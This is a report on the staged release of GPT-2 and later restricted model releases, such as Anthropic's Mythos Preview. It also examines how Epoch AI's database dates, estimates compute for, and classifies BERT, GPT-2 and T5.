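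Two master's students at Brown University came much closer. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August and reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, the news-writing model, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data from Reddit links. Several attempts to reach the GPT-2 researchers failed, so they guessed at the filtering rules. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. The perplexities put their copy far ahead of Leahy's, though they don't prove that it wrote stories as good as GPT-2's.

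OpenAI's delay kept a comparable model from the public for about six months. That was roughly what people had expected, since Howard had predicted at least a couple of months and Zelikman a few. It also matches what OpenAI had claimed for the delay. Several organisations could build such a model well before August, but the general public could not. OpenAI and its partners used the time to study readers, detectors and possible attackers. Zelikman had hoped that lawmakers would use the time too, and OpenAI testified to the US Congress in June 2019.

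The third project, Grover, raised the possibility that delay might do harm. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented it in May 2019, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2's. They found that Grover itself was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternative, and concluded that strong generators should be public. Gokaslan and colleagues cited this work as a reason to publish their copy, although OpenAI noted that the Grover team had at first kept its own larger versions private.

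The argument from Grover is weaker for GPT-2. OpenAI built its best detector on RoBERTa, not GPT-2, and trained it on sample texts that could be published without GPT-2's weights. However, defenders who want to study text from fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 need the weights to make those copies.

### What changed in publishing?

Some developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, which distributes language models, had decided not to release its large conversational model, and that the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. The Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI that spring to discuss publication norms. In June the two began work on questions for scientists to ask before they publish and on frameworks for publication decisions.

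That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues sent a survey to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). One question asked whether companies, governments and universities that do machine learning research should review work before publishing it. The survey defined such a review as a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing a piece of work. Twenty per cent agreed strongly and 39% somewhat, for a total of 59%.

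Agreeing to a discussion is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to withhold a model. In a question closer to the dispute over GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a general description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, but only 22% did for the trained model. Most of the others still thought sharing the model should be encouraged, so the typical respondent wanted openness but would allow exceptions. Only 17% of those invited took part, and they were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, though academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly in their views on sharing.

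The following year, the NeurIPS conference required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The survey report presents these steps as part of the same shift in norms but gives no evidence that GPT-2 caused them.

Staged release did not last. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and offered access through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the company's own computers and receive its output. A company can monitor an API for misuse and cut off a customer, whereas it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But outside researchers can study the model only on the company's terms, so the move to a closed system that Anandkumar had feared went further than it had with GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the industry's usual approach became to test a model, add safeguards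 and then release it, with some companies using an API and others, like Meta, releasing open weights.

### How does the decision look now?

Training a model like GPT-2 has become cheap. Willison put the cost of a "GPT-2 class" model at about $20 in 2024, without saying which of GPT-2's four sizes he meant. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They were far more capable than the model it had withheld.

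By March 2025, OpenAI's own view of the episode had changed. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published that month, presents GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and traces that caution to an old belief that AI would reach human-level ability in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had left the company, rejected this account. He said, Nolan reports, that no part of the GPT-2 decision had depended on such a jump, and that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

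The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI was drawing the wrong lesson. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he argued that when a technology improves exponentially, people who wait until they can see its effects will always respond too late. The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear. That is stronger evidence against its forecast than against its nine-month delay, because nobody could have known the outcome in February 2019 and OpenAI could not have reversed a release.

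Serious misuse did come later, with much stronger models. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. This fits Howard's expectation that the worst abuse would come from foreign governments, though he was thinking of disinformation. Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, so keeping them private was not enough to prevent the attacks.

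In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-2. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) noted that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw such limited releases as marketing, an accusation also made about GPT-2.

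Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on expert-level hacking tasks that no AI could complete before April 2025, and the model succeeded 73% of the time. However, Scientific American reports that the test systems lacked many real-world protections. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the magazine that many cybersecurity professors considered the model "pretty much what was expected".

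Delaying Mythos Preview also had a more definite purpose than delaying GPT-2. About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, much like the security practice Howard had described. No similar fix existed for readers who might believe GPT-2's stories. Willison thought Mythos Preview's risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

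Nature's *Too dangerous to release* (2026) reported that a week later OpenAI released its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Helen Toner, CSET's interim director and a former member of OpenAI's board, expected more releases of this kind. Nature also mentioned reports that some people had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos.

The public waited about two months for a Mythos-class model, which Anthropic released on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The model, Claude Fable 5, was a version for general use with new limits on what users could do with it (*Behold Mythos!*, 2026). OpenAI could not enforce such limits on GPT-2 once people had downloaded its weights.

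## How does Epoch AI's Notable Models database record these models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence, keeps a database of machine learning models from 1950 to today. Epoch records the date, size and training compute of each model where it can find or estimate them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

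Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes the collection as a resource for research on the history and future of AI. It began as the data for a single report on compute trends, and anyone can now download and reuse it with credit. Until July 2025, the documentation covered only notable models, which meet at least one of a list of criteria. Notable models are now a subset of a larger database, and Epoch AI counts 1,128 of them among its 3,731 models.

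### How does a model get in?

Epoch AI adds a model if reliable documents show that it existed and mattered to machine learning, if it learned from data, and if someone trained it. SNARC, a learning machine from 1952, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. A historically important theoretical work on similar networks doesn't qualify because it reported no trained model.

Epoch AI's staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements, suggestions from the public and a weekly automated search for new releases. Coverage of language models is much better from 2018 onwards (1,801 models) than for 2010 to 2018 (131 models).

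A model in the database counts as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best existing model for some task of real interest, usually according to a recognised benchmark.
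- It has comparable historical significance.
- Epoch's staff judge it to be as notable as models that meet the other criteria.

Epoch AI gives the citation threshold as 5,000 in its documentation but 1,000 in the FAQ on its data page. The discrepancy could affect a model that has, say, 2,000 citations and meets no other notability criterion. It doesn't affect BERT, GPT-2 or T5, which all set records on well-known benchmarks. Training cost alone would probably not have qualified GPT-2, since Howard estimated it at $50,000 to $100,000.

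### What does each record contain?

The publication date can be the day a model's developer published, announced or released it. Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure for training compute if there is one and otherwise estimates it.

Each record has one confidence label for compute, parameters and data set size together, based on the least certain of the three. "Confident" means that the true value should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 30.

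The accessibility field shows whether the public can download a model's weights and, if so, whether the licence restricts their use. If the public cannot download the weights, the field shows whether people can use the model through an API or a website, or not at all. A separate field covers the training code.

Epoch AI lists these values for the three models:

| Model | Recorded date | Training compute (FLOP) | Number of chips |
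|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 11 October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 64 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 14 February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Not recorded |
| T5-3B | 23 October 2019 | 9.0 × 10²¹ | Not recorded |
| T5-11B | 23 October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 512 |

By these figures, T5-11B took about 17 times as much compute as GPT-2 and nearly 120 times as much as BERT-Large, which came out a year earlier.

### Where do the compute figures come from?

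Epoch AI has two main ways to estimate compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Developers rarely report this share, which is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. For a language model, the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

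where a token counts again each time the model reads it. The 6 comes from the two stages of each training step. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many.

**BERT-Large.** The model has 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues trained it for a million steps, with 256 sequences of text in each. If every sequence had the maximum of 512 tokens, BERT-Large read about 131 billion tokens:

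6 × (3.4 × 10⁸) × (1.31 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is close to the recorded 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But long sequences take disproportionately more compute, so Devlin and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. The average length was therefore about 166 tokens, which gives a total of about 43 billion tokens and about 0.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The BERT paper doesn't settle which total is right. Devlin and colleagues describe about 40 passes through 3.3 billion words, which fits the larger total. The smaller total would mean about 13 passes. The larger total would be correct if they used four times as many sequences per step while training on short sequences, but they report only one batch size. If the smaller total is correct, the recorded value is slightly more than three times the true value, just outside the range for a "Confident" record.

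Epoch's pages are also inconsistent about whether training compute includes fine-tuning. This makes little difference for BERT, because fine-tuning took much less compute than pre-training, which ran for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs.

Google trained T5-11B for a million steps, each with 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 1.05 trillion tokens. With 11 billion parameters, the formula gives 6.9 × 10²² FLOP, twice the recorded value. The formula gives too high a figure because it assumes that every token passes through every parameter, while each token in T5 passes through only the encoder or the decoder, each of which has about half the parameters. Halving the result gives 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.

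Epoch probably made the same correction. If the training text is rounded to a trillion tokens, the halved formula gives exactly the recorded 3.3 × 10²² for T5-11B and 9.0 × 10²¹ for a model with 3 billion parameters.

**GPT-2.** OpenAI published the number of parameters and the size of the WebText data set (40GB), but not how many times GPT-2 went through the data or how many chips were used. Nobody can count the operations without the first number or use the hardware method without the second.

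The recorded 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP implies that the 1.5B model processed about 210 billion tokens in training. WebText holds about 10 billion tokens, assuming roughly four bytes per token, so this would be about 21 passes over the dataset. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) used figures from another report to estimate about 42 passes, but called the numbers "shaky". That many passes would double the compute to about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two estimates are within a factor of 3 of each other, which is good agreement by the database's standards.

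### What does GPT-2's record leave out?

The database lists the 1.5B GPT-2 model under the day OpenAI announced it in February 2019, but the public could not download it until November. A chart of open-weight models that used this date would therefore show it as open nine months too early. The November date would be too late for a chart of when models were developed, because OpenAI had trained the model and described its results by February.

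The accessibility field has the same limitation. It has no dates, so "open weights" is accurate for GPT-2 today but would have been wrong for most of 2019. In the notes column of *Compute-intensive models*, a table of larger systems, Epoch explains that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence for Meta's Llama 3.1. A similar note could list GPT-2's four release dates, but someone who sorts or filters the data by label would miss it.

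When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Its list of compute values omits GPT-2's 124M, 355M and 774M models, although for most of 2019 these were the only versions OpenAI had released. It also omits the smaller BERT, despite its many downloads. The preference suits studies of how fast the largest training runs have grown, but it makes the database a poor guide to which models people used.

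### Were these models "pre-frontier"?

All three models are very small by current standards, but whether "pre-frontier" is an accurate label for them depends on which of two Epoch categories it refers to.

The first category, large-scale models, has a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes this as roughly the scale of GPT-3 and above, and some AI regulations use the same threshold. BERT-Large, GPT-2 and T5-11B all fall below it.

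The second category, frontier models, compares each model with others available when it came out. Epoch's pages give two definitions. In its guide to the database's fields, Epoch AI counts models that were in the top five by training compute at their release. On its data page, Epoch AI counts the top ten. Ranking the recorded compute values at each model's own date gives the following:

| Model | Share of 10²³ FLOP | Rank at its recorded date | Frontier model? |
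|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.3% | 14th | No |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 2% | 4th, tied with AlphaGo Lee | Yes, by both definitions |
| T5-11B | 33% | 1st | Yes, by both definitions |

T5-11B used more compute than any earlier model on the list. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, passed it a week later, on 30 October 2019, with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller T5-3B was also among the top five for compute when it was published.

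BERT-Large ranks lower than its fame might suggest because several game-playing, image and translation systems had already used more compute. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an online essay, notes that influential models of this period were often the largest of their time in parameters or data. Such models did not necessarily use the most compute.

GPT-2's place in the top five is less secure than T5-11B's. GPT-2 would rank seventh if its true compute were a third of the recorded value. Its rank depends even more on the choice of date. Eleven models on the list had used more compute by the end of October 2019, so dating GPT-2 to November would have put it no higher than 12th and outside both definitions.

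Epoch also revises its records. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, placed two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, above 10²³ FLOP. The current list gives them 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the earlier values. If only those two earlier values were restored, GPT-2 would drop from the top five to a tie for sixth.

"Pre-frontier" is therefore the wrong term for GPT-2 and T5-11B, at least on current records. "Below the large-scale threshold" is accurate for all three models but could still mislead. According to InfoQ (2022), the report for which Epoch first built the database used a similar term, "Large Scale Era", for a period that began in 2015 with very large models such as AlphaGo. All three language models appeared after that era began.

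### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines several measures of ability into one score. Since January, the most capable open models had trailed by four months on average. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example of such a lag. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days after Kimi's release.

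This measure can't show how far open models trailed in 2019, because GPT-4, from March 2023, is among the oldest models with a score. Extending the index to BERT would be difficult because BERT doesn't write answers and needs fine-tuning for each task, whereas GPT-2's headline results were zero-shot.

The division into open and closed models also works poorly for 2019. Google published the weights of BERT and T5, so open models had no closed original to catch up with. The nine months for which OpenAI withheld the finished GPT-2 are not comparable to the four-month figure for 2026, which measures how long other developers took to match a score.

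Comparing models by compute is rougher but goes back further. In late October 2019, the model with the most compute on Epoch's list was T5-11B, which Google offered for free. Rahman and colleagues identify Google's Meena, from January 2020, as the first language model above 10²³ FLOP. The first downloadable model at that level, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, more than two years later.
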